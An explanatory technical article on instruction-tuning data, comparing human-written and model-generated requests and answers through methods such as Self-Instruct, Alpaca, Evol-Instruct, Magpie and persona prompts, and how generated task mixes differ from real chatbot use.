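# Instruction data written by language models: inherited task mix, style and errors, and how it compares with human data

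## Instruction tuning, and where its data comes from

Instruction tuning, which many engineers call "supervised fine-tuning", further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of a request and a good answer. It turns a model that continues text into one that responds to requests. OpenAI paid people to write these pairs for its first instruction-tuned models, released in beta in early 2021. Today other language models write most such pairs, because a generated example costs far less than a human one. Engineers call the model that writes the examples the teacher and the model in training the student. The student comes to resemble its data, so whoever writes the data strongly influences the finished model, including how often its statements are true.

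### What a pretrained model does with a request

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it on a vast amount of web text, then generate text by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. This procedure treats a question like any other text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "What is the capital of France?". A pretrained model might well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because questions on web pages often appear in lists.

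A base model usually already has the knowledge needed to answer a question. When Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly named George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there, it continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

OpenAI's GPT-3, the model used in much of the early work, behaved the same way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it wrote three more story requests. When they showed it some code and asked what a list in it was for, it gave four multiple-choice options with no answer. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they report that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time,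 so it can follow instructions, but not reliably. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues a request as if it were on a random web page, so a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old may produce theories of gravity and the Big Bang.

Instruction tuning teaches the student when to answer and when to stop. Developers wrap every example in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and where the assistant's turn begins and ends. After enough examples, the student follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn with an answer and then the marker that closes it.

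Instruction tuning took little computation at first. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as "unlocking" abilities GPT-3 already had, using under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that the supervised part alone took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. On this account, a model acquires most of its knowledge of the world before tuning, which matters a great deal when a training answer contains a claim the model never learned. Lambert accepts this account for light tuning but thinks it fails for the strongest current models, whose developers use much more compute after pretraining, largely for reinforcement learning.

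### The training loss

Take a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The loss on this example is the negative log-probability that the student gives to the answer:

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. The sum covers only the answer because developers mask the request's tokens out of the loss, though the student still receives them as context. Apart from the masking and the data, this is the same loss as in pretraining.

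A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student assigned it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the student assigned it 0.01. The largest corrections therefore come from the tokens to which the student assigned the lowest probability, as *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) points out. The paper uses the same formula for answers by human annotators and answers by a stronger model, with no term for who wrote the answer or whether it is true.

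What does the student move toward, then? Write $q(x)$ for the distribution of requests in the dataset and $q(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of answers to a given request. The average loss over the data is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(y \mid x)} \left[ -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log q(y \mid x)$ inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

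$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(x)} \Big[ H\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the answers in the data are, and changing the student does not affect it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's distribution of answers is from the data's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so lowering the loss means moving the student's distribution toward the data's.

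Suppose, for example, that 80% of the answers to some request open with a cheerful greeting and 20% do not. A student's loss on that choice is lowest, at 0.50, if it also greets 80% of the time. The loss is 0.69 if it greets half the time, and 0.93 if it greets 99% of the time, because it then gives very little probability to answers that do occur. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, call supervised fine-tuning "mode-covering" because the student must give some probability to everything in the data, including its less common habits. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that at the end of training, the student's answers have more entropy than the data by exactly the KL divergence that remains. A student that cannot match its data therefore ends up more spread out than the data, on average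 over the training examples.

In practice, a dataset usually holds one answer per request, so the student can learn $q(y \mid x)$ only by generalising across similar requests, and repeated passes let it memorise the answers instead. Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes over their demonstrations. The loss on held-out examples was already getting worse after the first pass, but human ratings of the answers kept improving.

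Instruction tuning usually masks the request, giving its tokens a weight of zero in the loss and the answer tokens a weight of one. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that masking the request may leave the student weak on unfamiliar requests, and that full weight on the answer encourages overfitting to common answer patterns. The paper proposes adjusting the two weights separately. A student trained with some weight on the requests would also learn to write requests like those in its data.

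### Requests and answers as separate influences

Every pair in the dataset has probability $q(x)\,q(y \mid x)$, and the two factors affect the student differently. The first, $q(x)$, determines the task mix, meaning the share of each kind of request, and so sets how much weight each kind gets in the averaged loss. If a third of the requests are trivia questions, a third of the examples train the student on trivia. When a kind of request never occurs, the student gets no direct training on it and has to generalize from the requests it did see.

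Style and factual claims enter through $q(y \mid x)$. Style means the features of an answer that do not affect its truth, such as length, headings, lists and tone. The loss trains the student to match the data's style and its claims in the same way.

The split is not quite exact. Requests help decide which facts the answers have to state, since a question about an obscure person calls for either an obscure claim or an admission of ignorance. Answer length also changes how much each example counts in training, because a longer answer adds more terms to the loss. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared twelve instruction datasets whose average answer length ranged from 24 to 358 tokens. If the datasets at the two extremes were mixed in equal numbers of examples, the one with long answers would supply about 94% of the loss terms.

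### Demonstrations and preference data

A demonstration pairs a request with one answer to copy, and the loss above applies to demonstrations. Preference data pairs a request with two answers and labels the better one. Unlike a demonstration, it can show a student what to avoid.

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers train it so that $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, matches the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones relative to a frozen reference model. A model judge is a language model that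 developers use to pick the better of two answers, either in place of a human labeller or to grade finished models.

Studies in this literature often evaluate the trained student model in two ways. One is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects. The other is win rate, which is how often a human or model rater prefers the student's answer to a fixed comparison answer. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare students' answers to 805 requests with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

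The two measures can disagree badly. Wang and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets. The model trained on FLAN V2, which people built by adding written instructions to existing language-processing datasets, scored 50.6% on MMLU and had a win rate of 3.2%. The model trained on Open Assistant 1, which volunteers wrote from scratch, scored 43.3% on MMLU and had a win rate of 58.1%. Neither dataset contains generated text, so the choice between human and generated data can't explain this gap. A comparison of data sources can easily mislead if it reports only one measure.

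### How OpenAI collected human data for InstructGPT

InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' tuned version of GPT-3, is the usual reference point for human data. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The contractors wrote answers and ranked model outputs. At the start they also wrote the requests, because users of the untuned GPT-3 seldom sent it instructions. They made up some requests freely, based others on use cases from applications to OpenAI's waitlist, and wrote others as an instruction with several worked examples. Once an early tuned model was running, OpenAI used requests that customers typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models, taking up to 200 per user.

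| Stage | Requests from contractors | Requests from customers | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings, for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | An ordering of 4 to 9 model outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The contractors' 11,295 training requests cover fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks, because OpenAI made several training examples from one instruction by varying the worked examples shown with it. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on contractors' requests and 88 on customers'. Rankings gave far more data per request, since an ordering of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. Contractors wrote nearly nine tenths of the requests in the demonstration training set but only a fifth of those in the ranking training set, so this human baseline has more than one task mix. Open-ended generation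 made up 45.6% of the customers' requests, questions without a supplied text 12.4%, and brainstorming 11.2%.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran a comparison that suggests how much the task mix matters. They trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, an earlier version of the collection Wang and colleagues used, and did the same with a similar collection called T0. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's outputs to those of the model trained on the contractors' demonstrations only 30% of the time, and the T0 model's only 27%. The researchers attribute this to the collections' emphasis on classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted. That is plausible, but the datasets differed in their answers as well as their requests, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the task mix.

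The human data reflected the judgment of contract labellers and the instructions OpenAI gave them. Most comparisons had only one labeller, and when several people labelled the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness while collecting training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. The finished model hedged too much on simple questions, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect was partly because they told labellers to reward humility. Labellers still preferred its outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

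### Who writes the request, the answer and the label

With demonstrations there are two pieces of writing to assign, and preference data adds the label. The main combinations are these:

| Request | Answer | Preference label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | None | InstructGPT's demonstrations, Open Assistant 1 |
| Human | Model | None | ShareGPT, conversations that chatbot users shared |
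| Model | Model | None | Self-Instruct, Alpaca |
| Human | Model | Human | InstructGPT's rankings |
| Human or model | Model | Model | UltraFeedback |

When a teacher model answers requests written by people, $q(x)$ is human and $q(y \mid x)$ comes from the teacher. When the teacher writes both the requests and the answers, both distributions come from it, apart from any examples and topics people supply to steer it. The name "human preference data" is slightly misleading, since models usually write the answers and people only choose between them.

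Projects mix these sources, and the categories can overlap. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes training data for a family of Polish models: 38,106 examples by human authors, 33,789 that software converted from existing annotated datasets, and 5,679 generated examples. For some of the "human" dialogues, annotators corrected answers from early versions of the models. Pęzik and colleagues also mention that human authors now have to learn the style of chatbot answers to write training examples.

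The Polish project's proportions are unusual today. Lambert writes that human datasets of around 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By 2024, Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, used about a million demonstrations, most of them generated by language models. Lambert judges that generated data has largely replaced human data for demonstrations, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear whether the same is true for preference labels. Academic studies find model labels about as good as human ones, but the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

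## How a language model is made to write instructions and answers

To get a new training example from a teacher, developers have to give it some text to continue. That text can be a handful of existing tasks, one instruction to make harder, a description of a person, or almost nothing. Call it the context $c$. If developers pick contexts with probability $\pi(c)$, the requests follow this distribution before any filtering:

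$$q(x) = \sum_c \pi(c)\, p_T(x \mid c)$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution over text. Developers control $\pi$ and the filter, and the teacher supplies the rest. The main methods differ mostly in what they use for $c$.

### Self-Instruct

*Self-Instruct* (2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. Researchers at the University of Washington used the largest GPT-3 model to generate instruction data, then trained the same model on it. The model had no instruction tuning to begin with, so they couldn't just ask it for new tasks and instead wrote prompts that looked like unfinished documents for it to continue.

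They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. Of these, 25 were classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers.

The first prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists eight instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:" for GPT-3 to continue. Six of the eight instructions come from the human seeds and two from GPT-3's output in earlier rounds, so three-quarters of the examples are always human-written, however large the pool of generated tasks grows. Generation stops when the list reaches number 16, so one call gives at most seven new instructions.

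The teacher determines the subject, difficulty and wording of each new task. The researchers sampled each token only from the most likely candidates that together held half the probability, which narrowed the teacher's output by excluding rarer continuations. They also penalized tokens that had already appeared, which pushed it toward variety.

Next, GPT-3 labels each new instruction as classification or other, with no human check. Its prompt contains 12 classification seed instructions and 19 others, each with the correct label. For example, "Select the oldest person from the list" counts as classification, but "Rank these countries by their population" does not.

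The two kinds of task are separated because they need different treatment in the third step, where GPT-3 writes the instances. An instance is an input, if the task needs one, and an output. For "Sort the given list ascendingly", the input is a list of numbers and the output is the sorted list. GPT-3 normally writes the input before the output, but this worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly all the examples had the same label.

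The researchers therefore reversed the order for classification tasks. GPT-3 first lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one, such as a happy sentence for "positive" and a complaint for "negative". This spreads the examples across the labels, though GPT-3 still determines which labels exist and what a typical complaint looks like. In either order, nobody supplies a reference answer, so whatever GPT-3 writes becomes the training target.

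### The similarity filter

A model that continues lists of tasks produces many near-copies, so the researchers added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7.

ROUGE-L is a measure that researchers originally used to grade automatic summaries. It finds the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then precision is $L/n$, recall is $L/m$, and the score is their harmonic mean:

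$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the pool already holds "Write a short poem about the sea", which has seven words. The teacher generates "Write a short story about the sea". The two share six words in order, so the score is $12/14 = 0.86$ and the filter rejects the new instruction. The teacher then generates "Compose some verses describing the ocean". This has six words and shares only "the" with the poem instruction, so the score is $2/13 = 0.15$ and the filter keeps it.

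If the aim is a variety of tasks, the filter is wrong both to reject the request for a story, which is a new task, and to accept the request for verses about the ocean, which repeats an earlier one. Because ROUGE-L compares wording, the filter doesn't stop a teacher model from returning to the same few subjects in different words.

The remaining filters are simple rules. They remove instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", which GPT-3 usually could not handle. They also remove duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that repeat the input. None of these rules checks whether an output is true. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 200 instances and judged only 58% of the outputs acceptable.

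### What Self-Instruct produced

The procedure produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances for about $600 in API fees, or roughly 0.7 cents per instance. The outputs were short, averaging 19 words. Classification tasks made up 14% of the seeds and 22% of the generated instructions. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the data for two passes, computing the loss only on the outputs, which cost another $338.

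They tested it on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language-processing tasks with written instructions, using 100 examples per task. The score is again ROUGE-L, now comparing the model's answer with a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. All the models here have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Instruction data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | T0 collection (50,000 examples) | 37.9 |
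| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI's human annotations and user data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | Training tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions (50,000 examples) | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | The same, plus Self-Instruct | 51.6 |

The jump from 6.8 to 39.9 somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Untuned GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, and the researchers set no stop sequence for it. Extra words lower a ROUGE-L score, so part of the gain must come from learning to answer briefly and then stop. A better comparison is with text-davinci-001, which OpenAI trained on human data and which scored less than a point higher.

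These benchmark tasks lean toward classification, though, and OpenAI's customers mostly wanted other things. The researchers therefore wrote 252 everyday requests, such as drafting an email, and two of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which model had produced each one. Their model gave acceptable answers, including those with minor flaws, 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001. That is close for a model that learned from its own output, although the graders had a stake in the result.

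Two smaller experiments showed that improving the answers helped the student more than adding further answers of the same quality. On the everyday requests, the gains almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions. When the researchers kept the generated requests but had the best general-purpose model then available rewrite all the answers, the student did 10% better.

### Alpaca

Soon afterwards, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University built *Alpaca* (2023). They kept the 175 seeds but generated the data with text-davinci-003, a stronger model that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. They then trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data, which therefore came from a different and far more capable model.

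A tuned teacher makes the job easier because the prompt can state the requirements for new tasks directly instead of being written as an unfinished list. The Stanford group asked for 20 instructions per call, which cut the cost sharply because the fixed part of the prompt was shared across more examples. The group also dropped the sorting step and, with it, the output-first order, so the balance of labels in classification tasks was left to the teacher.

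The result was 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

The five student authors then compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, in a blind test on requests from the Self-Instruct evaluation set. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With only 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate on such requests could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The requests were also single-turn tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts, where a short, fluent answer is often enough. The test could therefore show that Alpaca had learned to answer in the style of text-davinci-003, but not that a 7-billion-parameter model had acquired its teacher's knowledge. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was limited, and they noticed that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003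 did.

A university group could now spend about $600 to produce a model that behaved like a commercial assistant. The group could not sell the model, because OpenAI's terms prohibited using OpenAI's outputs to develop competing models.

### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

Self-Instruct and Alpaca both show the teacher a sample of tasks and ask for more of the same, with nothing in the prompt to make the new tasks harder. Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), has the teacher rewrite an existing instruction to make it more complex, then repeats the process on the result. For example, "Write a poem about the sea" might become a request for a fourteen-line poem about the sea that never mentions water, and then for one that must also work as a weather warning. *WizardLM* mixed the instructions from all the rounds and trained LLaMA on them.

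The WizardLM team used a model to write instructions because people are slow and expensive, and may also struggle to write highly complex instructions. On the hardest part of the team's test set, human raters preferred WizardLM's answers to ChatGPT's. With GPT-4 as judge, WizardLM reached over 90% of ChatGPT's capacity on 17 of 29 skills and scored lower on the rest.

In this design, the subject comes largely from the starting instruction, and the teacher determines what "more complex" means. A bigger teacher is not necessarily better at this. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) compares the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 as teachers over three rounds of rewriting. Students trained on the smaller model's instructions scored higher on IFEval, a test of instructions whose constraints a program can check. The paper attributes declines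 in performance to instructions that had become overly complex and hard to understand. The Self-Instruct finding that a stronger model's answers help therefore does not necessarily apply to instructions.

### An empty user turn

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed both the seeds and the prompt. They sent Llama 3 Instruct only the part of its chat template that opens the user's turn. A user's request usually comes next, so the model wrote one and ended the turn. They then put this request into the full template, and the same model answered it.

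Since $c$ is the same for every example, $q(x)$ is the teacher's own distribution of user requests. Developers usually mask requests out of the loss during tuning, so it is a little surprising that a tuned model has a usable distribution of them. Xu and colleagues found that the method works even on models tuned this way. They suspect that such models memorise this distribution implicitly, but did not test this.

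The method is cheap. The 8-billion-parameter model produced 3 million examples on four GPUs, taking 1.55 hours for the requests and 50 hours for the answers, which therefore account for nearly all of the cost. Every 1,000 examples cost $0.12, compared with $1.10 for the 70-billion-parameter model and about $7 for Self-Instruct.

Xu and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B base model on various datasets and had a GPT model judge the answers against GPT-4 Turbo's, with win rates corrected for answer length. Training on 100,000 examples that they made with the Self-Instruct method, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama as teacher, gave a win rate of 7.2%. Training on 300,000 unfiltered Magpie examples from the same teacher gave 22.0%, close to the 22.9% of Meta's own tuned version. The Magpie set's larger size probably explains little of the difference, because a different generated dataset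 with 6.47 million examples reached only 9.1%.

The student trained on filtered data from the 70-billion-parameter teacher did less well on knowledge and reasoning. It scored 64.3% on MMLU, slightly below the 65.6% from Evol-Instruct data. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored 47.9%, while Meta's version scored 71.7%. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the small proportion of reasoning requests in the data. They then added a system prompt, a preliminary instruction in which they told the teacher it was a chatbot for a particular field, such as mathematics, and described the questions it might receive. Another 150,000 examples of maths, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 63.1%. Because the task mix the teacher produced on its own did not suit them, the researchers had to go back to choosing contexts by hand.

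### Personas, and human text as the answer

Persona Hub instead makes $c$ different nearly every time. It is a collection of about a billion short descriptions of people, which researchers at Tencent derived from web text with language models in 2024. The developer samples a description and asks the teacher for a task that such a person might pose, or one that draws on that person's life. If asked for a maths problem to suit a beekeeper, the teacher will probably write about hives and honey yields, and for a night-shift nurse it will probably write about doses and rotas. This produces tasks on a wide range of subjects with almost no effort. The teacher fills in everything the description leaves out, so the tasks can include any stereotypes it has learned about what nurses or beekeepers want to know.

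Persona prompts are now standard. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used them to produce requests with precise constraints for its open model of the same name. A teacher model answered these requests, and a program discarded the answers that broke a constraint. The institute tested the data by adding up to 100,000 examples to a small base mix, and the student's IFEval score rose from 35.7 to 70.4. Adding real conversations and volunteer-written requests to the same base raised the score only to 48.8, so the gain came from more than adding chat data. This kind of gain is also the easiest to get from generated data, because a program can check the constraints in both the training examples and the test.

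In all of these designs, the teacher writes the answer. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead took human-written documents from the web and had a lightly tuned LLaMA write an instruction that each document could answer. The same model then selected the best pairs for training. After two rounds, the model ranked above every other LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard, excluding those that had learned from a stronger model's outputs. The teacher still determines the requests and which documents count as good answers, but people wrote the claims in those documents.

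### What a current open mix contains

Most companies do not publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, so it is possible to count who wrote what in Olmo 3, which came out in late 2025. The instruction-tuning set for the version that answers directly, without a long chain of reasoning, has 2,152,112 requests from 22 sources. Grouping these by the origin of the request gives the following:

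| Who wrote the request | Main sources | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), Aya (multilingual), FLAN, Open Assistant | 499,506 | 23% |
| A language model | Persona-based maths and code, Evol-Instruct code, simulated tool use | about 562,000 | 26% |
| Mixed, adapted or unclear | Logic and reasoning puzzles, Python problems, precise constraints, science, safety | about 1,090,000 | 51% |

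Language models therefore wrote between a quarter and about three-quarters of the requests. The range is wide because many sets are hybrids. For the precise-constraint set, for instance, the institute took requests from an older mix and added new constraints to them.

Models wrote a much larger share of the answers. The institute replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For most of the tool-use examples, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 wrote the entire exchange, including the user's messages and the tool outputs. Any remaining human answers are probably mostly in Aya, FLAN and Open Assistant, which together make up 9% of the set.

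Olmo 3 also has a version that reasons at length before answering, and models wrote practically all of the answers in its training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 wrote new answers even for the requests from Open Assistant, which volunteers had already answered. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote about 78% of the 2.27 million examples in the mix for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Many of these examples share a request. The largest maths set contains 752,997 examples but only about 47,000 distinct problems, each repeated 16 times with different answers. Sixteen answers per problem give the student much more information about the teacher's distribution of answers, $q(y \mid x)$, than a single answer would.

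Filters have improved considerably since Self-Instruct. The institute ran generated code against test cases that GPT-4.1 wrote, and it used programs to check whether answers met constraints. It also sorted requests by topic and reduced the number of some kinds, such as basic greetings and requests for images. To remove traces of the teacher models, other filters dropped answers that named a different developer and reasoning that had too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. The accuracy checks work where a program can test the answer, but the main filters include no comparable check for factual claims in ordinary conversation.

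Models also produced the preference data. For many pairs, the institute took the preferred answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, without anyone comparing the two. It did this because further instruction tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made the reasoning model it was training worse, while training that model to prefer those answers to much weaker ones made it better.

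### Newer models in 2026

Reports on models from 2026 describe similar blends of new generated examples and public datasets, which are often generated themselves. The chip company NVIDIA is a major supplier of these datasets, and it released another collection for training after pretraining with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The instruction-tuning set in *Motif 3* (2026) comes mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using another NVIDIA set, written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, and notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on it takes on conditions from the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Through shared datasets like these, a few teacher models can pass their habits to many student models, including those whose developers never ran the teachers.

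Developers have also regained some control over the task mix. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for phones and other devices, describes a taxonomy of 1,511 narrow categories that the model's developers use to assign quotas and direct the generation of new data. They also added 116,600 generated examples aimed at gaps in the model's abilities. The Motif team used a preliminary instruction-tuned model to identify the error-prone decisions in failed attempts at multi-step tasks, then generated related cases with corrected actions. In both projects, $\pi(c)$ depends on where models fall short, which the earlier methods did not measure. For checking, *InfiX-V1* (2026) combines rules, code execution and model graders.

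Several of these pipelines add a stage called on-policy distillation, in which the student answers a request and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token of that answer. The MNN-Pocket and InfiX-V1 developers both use several teachers, and InfiX-V1's are specialists trained with reinforcement learning. This stage corrects the student's own errors, but the teachers' probabilities still determine what counts as an error. Human judgment can enter through the teachers. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" for conversation, which NVIDIA trained mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with newly collected preference data.

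## How the generated task mix differs from what people ask for

When a teacher model writes the requests, its tendencies determine how many examples of each task the student model is trained on. The resulting proportions rarely match real use. Some generated datasets concentrate on a few popular tasks, while others spread almost evenly over subjects that users seldom raise. How much this mismatch harms the student's performance depends mainly on whether training on one task also improves performance on others.

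### Why teachers repeat common requests

Requests sampled from a teacher model follow that model's own probabilities. If a kind of request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each draw, a developer who draws 50,000 requests has a 61% chance of never seeing it.

Developers often make this worse by excluding unlikely tokens to keep the text coherent. Suppose a teacher model would open its next task with "Write" 30% of the time, "Explain" 25%, "Classify" 15%, "Translate" 10%, and other words the remaining 20%. *Self-Instruct* keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach half the total probability. That would leave "Write" at 55% and "Explain" at 45%, so no task from this prompt could open with "Translate". Different example tasks in the prompt would change the probabilities, but the cutoff would still remove the least likely openings.

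The seed tasks also narrow the output, because the teacher tends to imitate them. Xu and colleagues note that new instructions are often too similar to the seeds, and that variety tends to fall as a generated dataset grows. Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024), in *LAB*, attribute the narrowing to choosing seeds at random. They argue that a prompt showing unrelated examples, such as a poem, a sorting task and a tax question, has no clear focus, so the teacher produces the kinds of task it generates most readily. This explanation is plausible, but they support it with only a diagram and no measurements.

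Filtering cannot correct these differences. A filter on wording doesn't remove tasks that have the same purpose but are phrased differently, and no filter can add a task that the teacher never wrote.

### What the Self-Instruct researchers measured

Self-Instruct used a parser to find the main verb of each generated instruction and its direct object, such as "write" and "essay". The 20 most common verbs, each paired with its four most common objects, covered 14% of the instructions, which the paper took as a sign of variety. But the parser found a verb and object in only 26,559 of the 52,445 instructions, since many of the rest were questions or had more complex clauses. The same 80 pairs therefore make up about 28% of the instructions in which it found both. We would need a similar count for real requests to tell whether the generated instructions are unusually narrow.

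The researchers think GPT-3's tendency to favour one label in classification tasks reflects biases the model already had. Language models do best on what is frequent in their pretraining text, so the researchers would not be surprised if Self-Instruct mostly helped with common tasks and left the student model brittle on uncommon or creative ones, though they did not test this.

### What people ask chatbots for

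Several public datasets record real chatbot use, and each is skewed by how its conversations were collected. *WildSEEK* (2026) describes WildChat as a million conversations, with over 2.5 million turns, from people who agreed to be recorded in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M has another million conversations, from a public site for trying out chatbots. ShareGPT contains only conversations that users chose to share.

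A few heavy users can change which tasks appear most common in a dataset. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that story writing is the most frequent task in a plain random sample of WildChat, but ranks fifth after controlling for IP address, behind explanation, information retrieval, code and text editing, in that order. ShareGPT has much higher rates of explanation, information retrieval and code than WildChat, probably because of what people think is worth sharing.

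Figures for ChatGPT as a whole come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that about three-quarters of conversations concern practical guidance, information or writing. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the shares as 29% for guidance, 24% each for information and writing, and 4.2% for programming. These shares change quickly, with information up from 14% and writing down from 36%. The same three uses still led in 2026, but OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* puts multimedia at 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image model that April. OpenAI cautions that its September 2026 data exclude enterprise accounts and its coding tool Codex, so they probably undercount business and technical use.

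Human-written datasets don't necessarily match these logs any better. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) compared ShareGPT with research datasets on Hugging Face. Question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of the research datasets, while nearly all the ShareGPT requests called for free-form text. A generated dataset can therefore be closer to real use than a human-written one from the older research tradition.

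### Topics in generated data

Xu and colleagues generated requests by prompting a model with an empty user turn, then used Llama 3 8B to sort them into categories. Over half were information seeking, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and maths. Xu and colleagues consider this close to what people ask for in practice. It is at least roughly similar to ChatGPT use, where guidance and information together make up 53% of messages. The two sets of categories differ, though, so a request for a recipe might be "information seeking" in one and "practical guidance" in the other. A teacher model trained on user requests should also reproduce their mix better than a plain pretrained model can.

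*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to label every example in two large open mixes, Tülu 3's instruction-tuning set and SmolTalk, a mostly generated set for small models. Tülu 3 is 36% maths, 25% information seeking and 15% coding, while editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together make up about 10%. Those four make up about 30% of SmolTalk, with maths at 23% and coding at 13%. Both mixes give coding at least three times its share of consumer ChatGPT messages. This difference comes from the developers, who deliberately added maths and code to improve those skills.

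Generated requests can also be spread too evenly across topics. Kucia and Gawlik (2026) built a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, they compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook wrote from the faculty's documents with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The three largest categories held 37% of the generated questions and 59% of the students'. Class schedules alone accounted for 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the generated ones. Internships were overrepresented about fourfold in the generated set, and thesis procedures about fivefold. Gemini Notebook wrote no questions in the academic calendar category, which made up 7.5% of the students' questions.

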